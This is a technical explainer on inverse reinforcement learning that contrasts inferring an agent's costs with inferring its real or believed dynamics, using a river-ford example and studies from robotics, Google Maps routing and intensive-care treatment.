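# Inferring Costs or Inferring Dynamics: Two Ways to Explain an Agent's Behaviour in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

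## What a demonstration can reveal about an agent

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to computer science in 2000. By then, economists had worked for more than a decade on a nearly identical problem called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields side by side. The agent, usually called the expert in the literature, may be a worker weighing job offers, a physician choosing treatments, a shopper redeeming coupons or a pilot flying a helicopter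 (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*). The observer works from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. They show the situations the expert faced, the actions it took and what happened next, but never the rewards.

An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and what it expects its actions to bring about. A physician who never prescribes a certain drug may dislike its side effects, or may expect it not to work. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning takes the consequences of actions as given and infers the goal. A smaller body of work does the reverse, inferring the consequences as a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action.

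Even a perfect transition model describes only where each action leads, not which outcome an agent prefers. Inferring such a model helps an observer recover the agent's goals only if the observer already knows some of them, or if the model corrects how the observer interprets the agent's later actions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) rely on both conditions in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They infer what a person believes about a system's controls from tasks where the person's goals are known, then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals on tasks where they are unknown.

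### Rewards, values and the softmax rule

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, by far the most popular model in the field according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model $P(s'|s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a car merging onto a motorway, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the actions might include braking and accelerating. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

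A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its value from a given state is the total reward the agent can expect by following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor shrinks rewards that lie further off. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The action value, written $Q$, is the expected total from taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

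$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

$Q$ is the reward for the present step plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. The reward $r$ represents what the agent wants, and $P$ represents where its actions lead. Most of the difficulties of the inverse problem arise because $Q$ combines the two.

Control engineers write the same model in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed: $c(s,a)=-r(s,a)$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that minimising total cost gives the same policy as maximising total reward. The two fields' conventions differ slightly, as control engineers tend to use positive costs that fall to zero at the target.

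A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest $Q$. That assumption suits data badly. People in what looks like the same state make different choices, and a model with a single best action assigns most of those choices a probability of zero. The usual remedy is the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its action value:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

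Good actions are common, slightly worse ones a little rarer, and terrible ones very rare. The action values that go with this rule satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$$

The left-hand part has the same form as before, but $V(s)$ is now a smoothed version of the value of the best available action. It is at least as large as that maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The equation has exactly one solution, because substituting an estimate into the right-hand side shrinks its error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. A reward function, a transition model and a discount factor therefore determine a single policy.

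Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in an agent's choices differently. Economists assume that the agent always picks its best option, but that each option's appeal includes a random shock only the agent sees. Computer scientists assume that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two assumptions lead to the same equations, so an observer could not distinguish them from any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust also include a scale $\sigma$ in the formulas, dividing every $Q$ by it. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes perfectly consistent. Setting $\sigma=1$, as above, means measuring value in units of the agent's noise.

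Turned around, the softmax rule is what lets an observer get from frequencies to values:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

How often an agent prefers one action to another gives the gap between their action values. It does not give the level of either.

### The road and the ford

A traveller at a fork wants to reach a goal worth 10. The road costs 2 and always leads to the goal, so its action value is $10-2=8$. Fording the river costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A traveller who fails to cross receives no reward, so the ford's action value is $10p-c$. The trip ends after one choice, so we can ignore discounting.

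An observer watches a great many trips and finds that the traveller takes the road 88% of the time and the ford 12% of the time. The logarithm of $0.88/0.12$ is almost exactly 2. Under the softmax rule the road must therefore be worth 2 more than the ford, which gives

$$8-(10p-c)=2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 10p-c=6$$

That is one equation with two unknowns, and quite different fords satisfy it.

| $p$ | $c$ | $10p-c$ | What the ford is like |
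|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | Fails one time in five, and costs the same as the road |
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | Fails two times in five, and costs nothing to try |
| 1.0 | 4 | 6 | Never fails, but is twice as costly as the road |

Any $p$ between 0.6 and 1 fits the observed behaviour, as long as $c=10p-6$. Watching more trips would let us estimate the 88% more precisely, but it wouldn't give us a second equation. The three fords are interchangeable only while conditions stay the same, since a new bridge or a dry summer would affect them differently.

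### Real dynamics and believed dynamics

So far, $p$ has stood for both the share of crossings that succeed and the share the traveller expects to succeed. The real dynamics are the transition model that governs the environment, and the believed dynamics are the one the agent uses when it chooses. The traveller's choice depends only on the believed dynamics, so the equation $10p-c=6$ constrains the believed $p$.

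People's beliefs about how the world responds to their actions can differ from how it actually responds. Reddy and colleagues mention tennis players who hit the ball into the net and drivers who skid on icy roads, and they cite a classic finding that people's judgements about moving projectiles are closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. An action that looks like a mistake may be nearly the best one available under the agent's beliefs. Fitting a model to the recorded outcomes does not recover those beliefs, because the agent acted on what it expected to happen, not on what did happen.

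Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, make the division explicit. They list the agent's reward, its believed dynamics $P_A$ and the real dynamics $P$ as separate unknowns, and write the log-probability of a demonstration (leaving aside its starting state) as

$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t|s_t;\,r,P_A)+\log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

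The first term, for choices, depends on the reward and the agent's beliefs, while the second, for outcomes, depends only on how the world works.

Suppose the observer records 100 trips, 12 of them by the ford, and nine or ten of those 12 reach the goal. The real $p$ is then around 0.8. The observer can use this to infer $c$ only by also assuming that the traveller's belief matches reality. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. With it, the observer can put $p=0.8$ into the equation and conclude that $c=2$. Otherwise, the observer must allow for a traveller who makes exactly the same choices but wrongly thinks the ford is perfectly safe and hates getting wet, so that $p=1$ and $c=4$.

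Twelve crossings is also a small sample. Coverage is the share of states, or of state and action pairs, that appears in the demonstrations. It tends to be low when the expert is good because, as Herman and colleagues point out, an expert's demonstrations show desired behaviour in desired states. For example, a traveller who never used the ford would leave no crossings to count.

### Three inference problems

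The standard problem is to find the reward given the dynamics. Arora and Doshi define it as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given a Markov decision process that is complete except for its reward. For the traveller, the observer would know $p$ and solve for $c$. In general, the reward is harder to pin down than it is at the fork, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell had already noticed this, and their examples include a reward of zero everywhere, which gives a perfectly rational agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

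In the reversed problem, the observer knows the reward and infers the dynamics. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) assume the observer knows everything except the true transition model and has data from an expert who acts almost optimally under it. They illustrate this with a two-state example, in which an expert who wants to reach a goal takes action $a_1$ and never tries $a_2$. If the goal is all that matters, $a_1$ must be the likelier way to reach it, so the observer has learned something about $a_2$ without seeing it used. Their main application is treating low blood pressure in intensive care, where a known reward is a plausible assumption because clinicians can say which outcomes are good far more easily than anyone can say how a particular patient will respond to a drug.

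Researchers can also work backwards from an agent's behaviour to its beliefs about the dynamics. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that recovers what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. It succeeds partly because the reward is hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and partly because the researchers restrict the form the beliefs can take.

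The remaining problem is to infer both the reward and the agent's model of the dynamics. Herman and colleagues attempt this, as do Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) applies the idea to agents that see only part of the state of the world, and its method recovered the right internal model for a simulated agent whose parameters the researchers knew. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, because an action's value depends on both reward and dynamics, an observer cannot tell a high reward from overly optimistic dynamics without some further restriction. At the fork, the observer cannot distinguish between the points on the line $c=10p-6$.

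The fork also shows that an observer can know exactly what the traveller believes about transitions and still not know what the traveller wants. Finding $p$ from $c$ required the observer to know that the goal was worth 10. If the goal is instead worth an unknown amount $g$, the road is worth $g-2$ and the ford $gp-c$, so a gap of 2 means that $c=4-g(1-p)$. If the observer knows that the traveller believes $p$ to be 0.8, the behaviour fits both a goal worth 10 with a ford that costs 2 and a goal worth 20 with a ford that costs nothing.

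Knowing what the traveller believes may still help the observer interpret the next trip. The observer might have learned, from trips with known stakes, that this traveller thinks the ford never fails. If the traveller later wades in on the way to an unknown destination, the observer has no reason to infer a taste for gambling, as someone might who assumed the traveller knew the real odds.

### Global and local cost functions

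A cost function assigns a number to every state and action, but demonstrations visit only some of them. A global cost function is meant to hold everywhere, so a planner using it in a new situation should behave sensibly. A local cost function fits only near the demonstrated paths. For the traveller, a local cost function might assign correct costs to the road and the ford but be useless for a ferry.

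In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) deliberately consider only the shape of the reward around the expert's path. Their method favours rewards under which the path sits near the top of a steep peak, so that any small deviation lowers the reward, and it ignores what the expert could have earned on a very different path. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. A method that assumed the whole route was optimal would have to infer that the driver wanted the detour. Levine and Koltun's method can learn how to take a corner from the same drive, but it learns nothing about which route to choose.

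A cost learned from demonstrations may explain behaviour only locally, near the demonstrated states, even when researchers want a global cost. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task to teach a robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. They represented the cost with a neural network, which returns a number for any state, and trained a controller alongside it. With the target cup in new positions, that controller poured successfully 84.7% of the time, but a new controller optimised against the learned cost alone succeeded only 34% of the time. On the easier dish task, both controllers succeeded every time. Finn and colleagues concluded that the costs learned for complex motor skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. None of the earlier sampling-based methods they compared had found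 good global costs for these tasks either.

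## The case for inferring the cost function

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to reproduce an expert's behaviour. It trains a program to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, and it needs neither a reward nor a transition model. Ng and Russell argued that the reward is still worth inferring because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they proposed using the inferred reward to teach a machine a skill or to find out what a natural system is optimising.

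A reward is succinct because a planner can work out the actions from it. In chess, the reward fits on one line (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), whereas a policy needs a move for every position. A reward is also robust and transferable because it can stay the same when the surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where blindly repeating an expert's trajectory would fail because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi relay a version of the argument from Russell, that even a slight change in transition noise can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies.

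In the fork-in-the-road example, suppose someone strings a rope across the river so that the ford always succeeds, and the traveller knows this. A copied policy would still choose the ford on 12% of trips. An observer who had correctly inferred that the ford costs 2 would calculate that it is now worth 8, the same as the road, and would predict an even split.

Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark. The country's tax on new cars had long been so high, and had varied so little, that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

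Both predictions require the observer to know the new transition model as well as the reward, and both require the agent's preferences to stay the same when its surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng present the superiority of the reward as a presupposition of all reinforcement learning and do not try to prove it.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights $w$ say how much each matters. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it accumulates on average:

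$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

The value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, their values differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

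Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and then it computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$. At that point, some mixture of the policies performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, although Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm need not recover that reward. This weakens the link to Ng and Russell's argument, because the guarantee covers performance in the environment where the expert acted, while the reward was supposed to be useful in other environments.

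### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

Many different weights can lead to policies that match the expert's features. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these policies, because a model should assume nothing beyond what the data require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the resulting method the most popular formulation of the field. "Causal" means that the method measures the randomness of each choice given only what the agent knows when it acts.

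Solving this constrained problem introduces one multiplier per feature, which penalises a mismatch in that feature. The multipliers, written $\theta$, serve as reward weights, so that $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The most random matching policy then follows the softmax choice rule, and the algorithm searches for the right $\theta$.

The observer first averages the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations to get the expert's counts $\mu_E$. This needs only the recorded trips, not a transition model. The observer also picks a starting guess for $\theta$.

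The backward pass next solves the soft Bellman equation from the last time step to the first, with $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ as the reward. At the last step, the action value is just the immediate reward. At every earlier step, it also includes the discounted soft value of the next state, averaged over the transition model $P(s'|s,a)$, which is used here for the first time. The softmax rule then turns the action values into a policy, $\pi_t(a|s)$.

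The forward pass works out which states that policy would visit. Let $D_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$, starting from the known distribution of first states. Then

$$D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a),\qquad \mu_\theta=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The transition model enters again, this time to carry probability from one step to the next. The sum on the right gives $\mu_\theta$, the feature counts the model expects. The gradient is the difference between the two sets of counts:

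$$\nabla_\theta=\mu_E-\mu_\theta$$

The observer raises a feature's weight slightly if the expert accumulates more of it than the model does, and lowers it slightly if the expert accumulates less. The observer then repeats both passes until the counts agree.

For the traveller, suppose the observer knows everything except the cost of the ford, assumes that crossings succeed with probability 0.8, and starts from a cost of 0. The ford and the road are then both worth 8, so the model predicts that the traveller will use the ford on 50% of trips, but the traveller used it on 12%. The gradient on the ford's weight is $0.12-0.50=-0.38$, so the observer raises the cost and tries again. The predicted and observed counts agree when the cost reaches 2.

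Gleave and Toyer show that choosing $\theta$ to maximise the probability of the demonstrations gives the same gradient. This version also works for rewards that are not weighted sums, such as neural networks, although the argument from maximum randomness no longer applies. The proof uses the transition model in a third place, by treating the next states in the demonstrations as draws from the same $P$ that the backward pass uses, so that most of the terms cancel. The cancellation is only approximate with a finite set of demonstrations, and it fails even with unlimited data if the observer's $P$ is wrong. Matching features and maximising probability can then give different answers.

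An earlier version of the method, from 2008, maximised the randomness of whole trajectories, including the part that comes from the environment. In a deterministic world the two versions agree, and the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that in a world with chance events, the simpler formula describes an agent that can guarantee a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty. Their example has a safe two-step path to a goal with reward 1, and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with reward −100. Under the formula, the agent can guarantee that the shortcut succeeds for a fixed penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the formula predicts that it will gamble, although the safe path is always better on average. An observer who fitted this formula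 to a cautious expert would have to invent some other reason for the caution.

### From a known model to samples

Each gradient step requires the observer to solve a complete planning problem with a complete transition model. This is feasible for a small grid of states but not for a robot arm, and later work on the method has largely been about avoiding this computation.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both passes with recorded trajectories. They looked for the distribution over trajectories that stays as close as possible to that of some baseline policy while matching the expert's features to within a tolerance. The solution is

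$$P(\tau|\theta)\;\propto\;D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot f(\tau)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $f(\tau)$ its feature totals, $D(\tau)$ the combined probability of its transitions and $U(\tau)$ the probability of its actions under the baseline. To estimate the expected features, the observer runs any convenient policy $\pi$ in the real system and reweights the results, a technique called importance sampling. A trajectory turns up with probability $D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)$, so its weight is

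$$\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)}=\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$$

The transition probabilities cancel. The observer still needs access to the system, but no longer needs to know how it works.

Boularias and colleagues compared this sampling method with maximum entropy inference using a transition model learned from random trajectories. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods found a reward close to the expert's from 10 demonstrations, though the researchers gave the model-based method the possible transitions between states, so it had to learn only how often actions succeeded. On a grid of 2,500 squares, where moves succeeded 70% of the time and trips began at random places, the learned model was inaccurate. The method that relied on it failed to identify the goal as valuable, and its policies earned an average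 reward of about zero. The sampling method recovered a reward similar to the expert's after only 10 random trajectories.

That result favours sampling over a bad model, and the cancellation removes the need for a known one. But if the baseline policy is uniformly random, the formula for $P(\tau|\theta)$ is the one that Gleave and Toyer warn about in worlds with chance events. It again assumes that the agent can influence how those events turn out.

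### Guided cost learning and the limits of a global cost

Random trajectories are a poor guide to a difficult task, because a robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever put a peg in a hole. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, improves the sampling policy along with the cost. The robot tries the task a few times, and the algorithm updates the cost using those attempts and the demonstrations, then adjusts the controller slightly towards behaviour that the new cost favours. The next attempts therefore fall where the current cost is low, which is where samples are most useful for estimating it. The algorithm still uses a transition model, but only a set of simple linear approximations that it fits to the robot's latest attempts and replaces each round.

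The change mattered on a real robot. With the same kind of neural network cost, guided cost learning did far better on both the dish and pouring tasks than the relative entropy method, which never placed the dish and poured successfully only 10% of the time. The experiment also illustrates why researchers want to infer costs. When Finn and colleagues wrote a cost for the dish task by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

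The learned costs worked less well than the controllers, since a new controller trained on the finished pouring cost usually failed. Finn and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the ways a task can vary. In their simulated tasks, they used 20 to 32 demonstrations to train neural networks with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. They added two penalties to compensate, one for costs that change abruptly along a trajectory and one for costs that fail to fall as a demonstration nears its end. Neither penalty supplies information about places the expert never went. The algorithm also concentrates its sampling on trajectories near good behaviour, so it never tests the cost elsewhere.

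Their remedy was to rerun the whole procedure for each new position of the cup, which gives the algorithm fresh samples of what differs there. The user can then keep the controller and discard the cost. This works, but it reverses Ng and Russell's argument, in which the cost was supposed to be the part that transfers. Finn and colleagues hoped that training on one new situation after another might eventually produce a cost that worked everywhere.

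*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) matches the expert's behaviour over short stretches of the task rather than over the whole task at once. At each state, the algorithm samples many short sequences of actions, weights them by the current cost, compares the results with what the expert did over the same stretch, and updates the cost. It then executes one action and repeats the process from the next state. This is meant to combine many local matches into one cost function, but it does not guarantee that the behaviour is the best possible over the whole task.

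Xu and colleagues prove that if the mismatch on every short stretch stays below a fixed bound, the gap between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. For behaviour cloning, the error can grow with the square of the length. Their algorithm beat several leading methods on most of their benchmarks, which ranged from a pendulum to a simulated four-legged robot with 111 state variables. But it needs a simulator that can restart from any point in the task, whereas the earlier methods had to restart only from the beginning. Restarting mid-task is easy in simulation but hard with a physical robot, such as one that is pouring almonds.

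### Routes in Google Maps

The largest application went back to a known transition model. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred what travellers care about from 110 million recorded trips and used another 10 million for validation. Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world use of the method as of August 2026.

Each of the about 200 million states is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next stretch. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, surface and road type. The largest version of the cost function has 360 million parameters, most of them individual adjustments for particular connections in the road network. To limit the computation needed for planning, the algorithm considers all the alternatives for the first few steps of a route and then assumes the traveller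 follows the single best path to the destination. Considering alternatives for ten steps gave the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with the standard maximum entropy method.

Barnes and colleagues counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the traveller's actual route exactly. They compared their method with choosing the fastest route after adjusting for hand-tuned penalties on things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Accuracy rose by 15.9% for driving worldwide and by 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which they had data only in some regions. These gains are relative. For driving, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to about 50%.

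| Cost function | Driving: exact matches | Two-wheelers: exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network on features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, separate adjustment for each connection | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Learning general preferences, such as how much travellers dislike distance or bad surfaces, accounts for less than half of the gain for driving. Most of the rest comes from the separate adjustments. The choice of algorithm makes little difference, since the new method beat the next-best form of inverse reinforcement learning by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The learned preferences are also partly local. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate cost function for each region, and accuracy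 fell when they applied one region's function to another.

Even with 360 million parameters, a cost function is far more succinct than a policy. A table of rewards needs one number for each state and action, while a table of policies needs a separate set of numbers for every destination, of which there are up to 200 million here. The company can also compute the cost of every connection once, store the results and use them in an ordinary route-finding program, whereas it would have to run a learned policy at every turn for each request.

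Road travel suits the approach for other reasons too. The map supplies the transition model, and a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, so the study can treat transitions as certain. In the fork example, this means $p$ is 1 and both the observer and the traveller know it, which leaves only the cost to infer. The goal of each trip is clear from where it ends, demonstrations are plentiful, and fast algorithms for finding the best path have existed for decades. Few of these conditions hold for a robot pouring almonds or a physician choosing a drug.

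Even on the road, some uncertainty about consequences remains. Barnes and colleagues account for traffic by including predicted travel time as a feature, but engineering constraints led them to use fixed predictions. A driver who avoided a road because they knew it was jammed that morning would therefore appear to dislike the road itself. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, so some routes probably reflect the app's suggestions as well as the travellers' own tastes.

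### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

The main objection to inferring a cost on top of assumed dynamics is that the inferred cost compensates for any error in them. The algorithm can adjust only $\theta$ to make the model's behaviour match the expert's. If the observer at the fork wrongly assumes that the traveller expects every crossing to succeed, the algorithm infers a cost of 4 instead of 2 and fits the observed trips just as well.

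The error shows up when conditions change. Once the rope makes the ford safe, the traveller will use it on half of all trips. The observer with the wrong model had already assumed the ford was safe, so the rope changes nothing in that model and the observer still predicts 12%. This is no better than copying the policy, so inferring a reward loses the advantage that was supposed to justify it.

Something similar happened in Nottingham, where the map data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned cost therefore penalised the road and favoured a long, narrow detour. The learned cost corrected this by attaching a large positive reward to the gated stretch. This produced the right route recommendation but a false account of what drivers want, because they do not particularly like the gate. If someone started locking the gate, the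 reward would keep favouring the route until the data changed.

Researchers who infer costs have several replies. Barnes and colleagues find such corrections useful because an unusually large one probably means there is a mistake in the map. Abbeel and Ng aim to perform as well as the expert, so a wrong reward does no harm as long as the learned policy matches the expert's features. But the features must match in the real environment, and a policy that matches them in a faulty simulator may not match them there. Boularias and colleagues and Finn and colleagues avoid relying on a faulty simulator by sampling from the real system.

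Xu and colleagues try to keep the dynamics out of the cost, as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also aims to do, by restricting the cost's form. They split the cost into a part that depends only on the state and a fixed penalty on large actions, and model the difference between the expert's intended action and the one that occurred as random noise. The state part should then stay the same when the noise changes. This separation depends on the cost having that form and on the simulator being accurate about everything except the noise.

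All these replies concern the real dynamics. If the traveller wrongly believes the ford is safe, the inferred cost will include that mistake, however accurately the observer has measured the river.

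## The case for inferring the real dynamics when the goal is known

An observer who assumes the wrong dynamics infers the wrong cost, so it makes sense to start from whichever of the two is better known and infer the other. The dynamics are better known in road travel, but the goal is better known when treating low blood pressure in intensive care, because doctors can say what they want more easily than they can predict a patient's response.

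Inverse Transition Learning takes the reward as known and infers the real dynamics from a near-optimal expert's choices as well as the recorded outcomes. Benac, Sharma and colleagues set out the method in *Inverse Transition Learning* (2024), and Benac and colleagues published it in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

### What an avoided treatment reveals

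The standard way to estimate a transition model is to count. If $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$, the estimate is

$$\hat P(s'|s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')+\delta}{\sum_{s''}\big(N(s,a,s'')+\delta\big)}$$

The small constant $\delta$, 0.001 in the experiments, prevents a division of zero by zero when the expert never took the action. In that case every next state gets the same probability. A hospital model built this way would predict that an untried treatment is equally likely to leave the patient in any condition, including the healthiest. For a very sick patient, that prediction can look better than the prediction for any treatment the doctors have used, so a program that plans with the model may recommend a treatment they avoided.

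The doctors' avoidance of the untried treatment is evidence that it leads to worse outcomes than the treatments they gave. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019) had already drawn this kind of inference in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, using a teacher's detours on a simulated farm. If the teacher goes out of the way to fetch a plough, that implies the other implements would not work on the field. Benac and colleagues turn this idea into inequalities that a transition model must satisfy.

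### From choices to constraints

The method assumes that the expert takes only acceptable actions, meaning those whose value is within a tolerance $\epsilon$, set by the observer, of the best action's value. This assumption replaces the softmax choice rule, under which the observer would infer a precise gap in value from how often the expert prefers one action to another. Instead, an action the expert takes occasionally is considered as acceptable as one the expert takes constantly. Benac and colleagues argue that clinicians often choose among drugs with similar effects without ranking them.

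The constraints come from the equation for the action value. Writing it out for two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, and subtracting, gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,b)=r(s,a)-r(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,b)\big]V^{\pi}(s')$$

where $\pi$ is the expert's policy. The observer already knows the rewards and the discount factor, so any limit on the left-hand side is a limit on where the two actions lead. If the expert takes $a$ and never takes $b$, then $a$ must be better by at least $\epsilon$:

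$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,b)\ge\epsilon$$

If the expert takes both, their values must lie within $\epsilon$ of each other:

$$\big|Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,b)\big|\le\epsilon$$

In the fork example, suppose the observer knows that the goal is worth 10 and that both routes cost 2, and sets $\epsilon$ to 1. The road is then worth 8, so a traveller who never uses the ford must value it at 7 or less. This means $10p-2\le 7$, so $p$, the probability of crossing successfully, is at most 0.9. With no crossings to count, the frequency estimate of $p$ is 0.5, because a crossing either succeeds or fails. This estimate already satisfies the inequality, so the method does not change it, whether the true probability is 0.1 or 0.9.

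For the traveller who uses the ford on 12% of trips, the ford's value must be within 1 of the road's, so $p$ is at least 0.9. The recorded crossings suggest a figure near 0.8, which the method would raise to 0.9. If the observer had set $\epsilon$ to 2, the estimate could have stayed at 0.8.

Benac and colleagues prove that if the expert is perfectly optimal and a model satisfies the constraints in every state, then the best policy under that model is the expert's. Under such a model, the expert's action is better than every alternative in every state, provided the agent follows the expert's policy afterwards. So no single change of action can improve the expert's policy, which means the policy is optimal. The theorem guarantees that a planner using the model will reproduce the expert's decisions, but not that the model is accurate. At the fork, for example, a planner given any $p$ up to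 0.9 would make the same decisions as the traveller who keeps to the road.

### Staying close to the recorded outcomes

Infinitely many transition models can satisfy the constraints. Inverse Transition Learning chooses the one closest to the observed frequencies, by minimising

$$\sum_{s,a,s'}N(s,a,s')\,\big[P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big]^2$$

subject to the constraints. The weight $N(s,a,s')$ protects well-documented transitions, since changing a probability that rests on 500 observations costs a hundred times as much as changing one that rests on five. Most of the adjustment therefore falls on actions that the expert rarely or never took.

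The $V^{\pi}$ in the constraints also depends on the transition model, through $V^{\pi}=(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}r_{\pi}$, where $P_{\pi}$ and $r_{\pi}$ are the transitions and rewards under the expert's policy. The matrix inverse can give the set of permitted models an irregular shape, and a search over that set may settle on a poor answer. Benac and colleagues avoid this by computing $V^{\pi}$ from the observed frequencies and holding it fixed. They consider this reasonable because $V^{\pi}$ depends mostly on the actions the expert took, which are the ones with data. Each constraint then becomes linear in $P$, and the problem becomes a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

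The solution satisfies the constraints for the old $V^{\pi}$, but it implies a slightly different $V^{\pi}$. The method therefore checks the result and, if any visited state still fails, recomputes the values, adds the new constraints to the earlier ones and solves again. For states missing from the data, it first assumes that the expert chooses at random, and in later rounds that the expert takes the best action under the latest model. It stops when the model separates acceptable from unacceptable actions in every visited state.

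### Sampling many models

A quadratic program returns a single model even when the data don't determine most of it. The Bayesian version keeps a distribution over models. It starts with a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, and updates it with the recorded counts. An untried action has no counts, so its distribution stays as vague as the prior. The method then rules out every model that violates the constraints.

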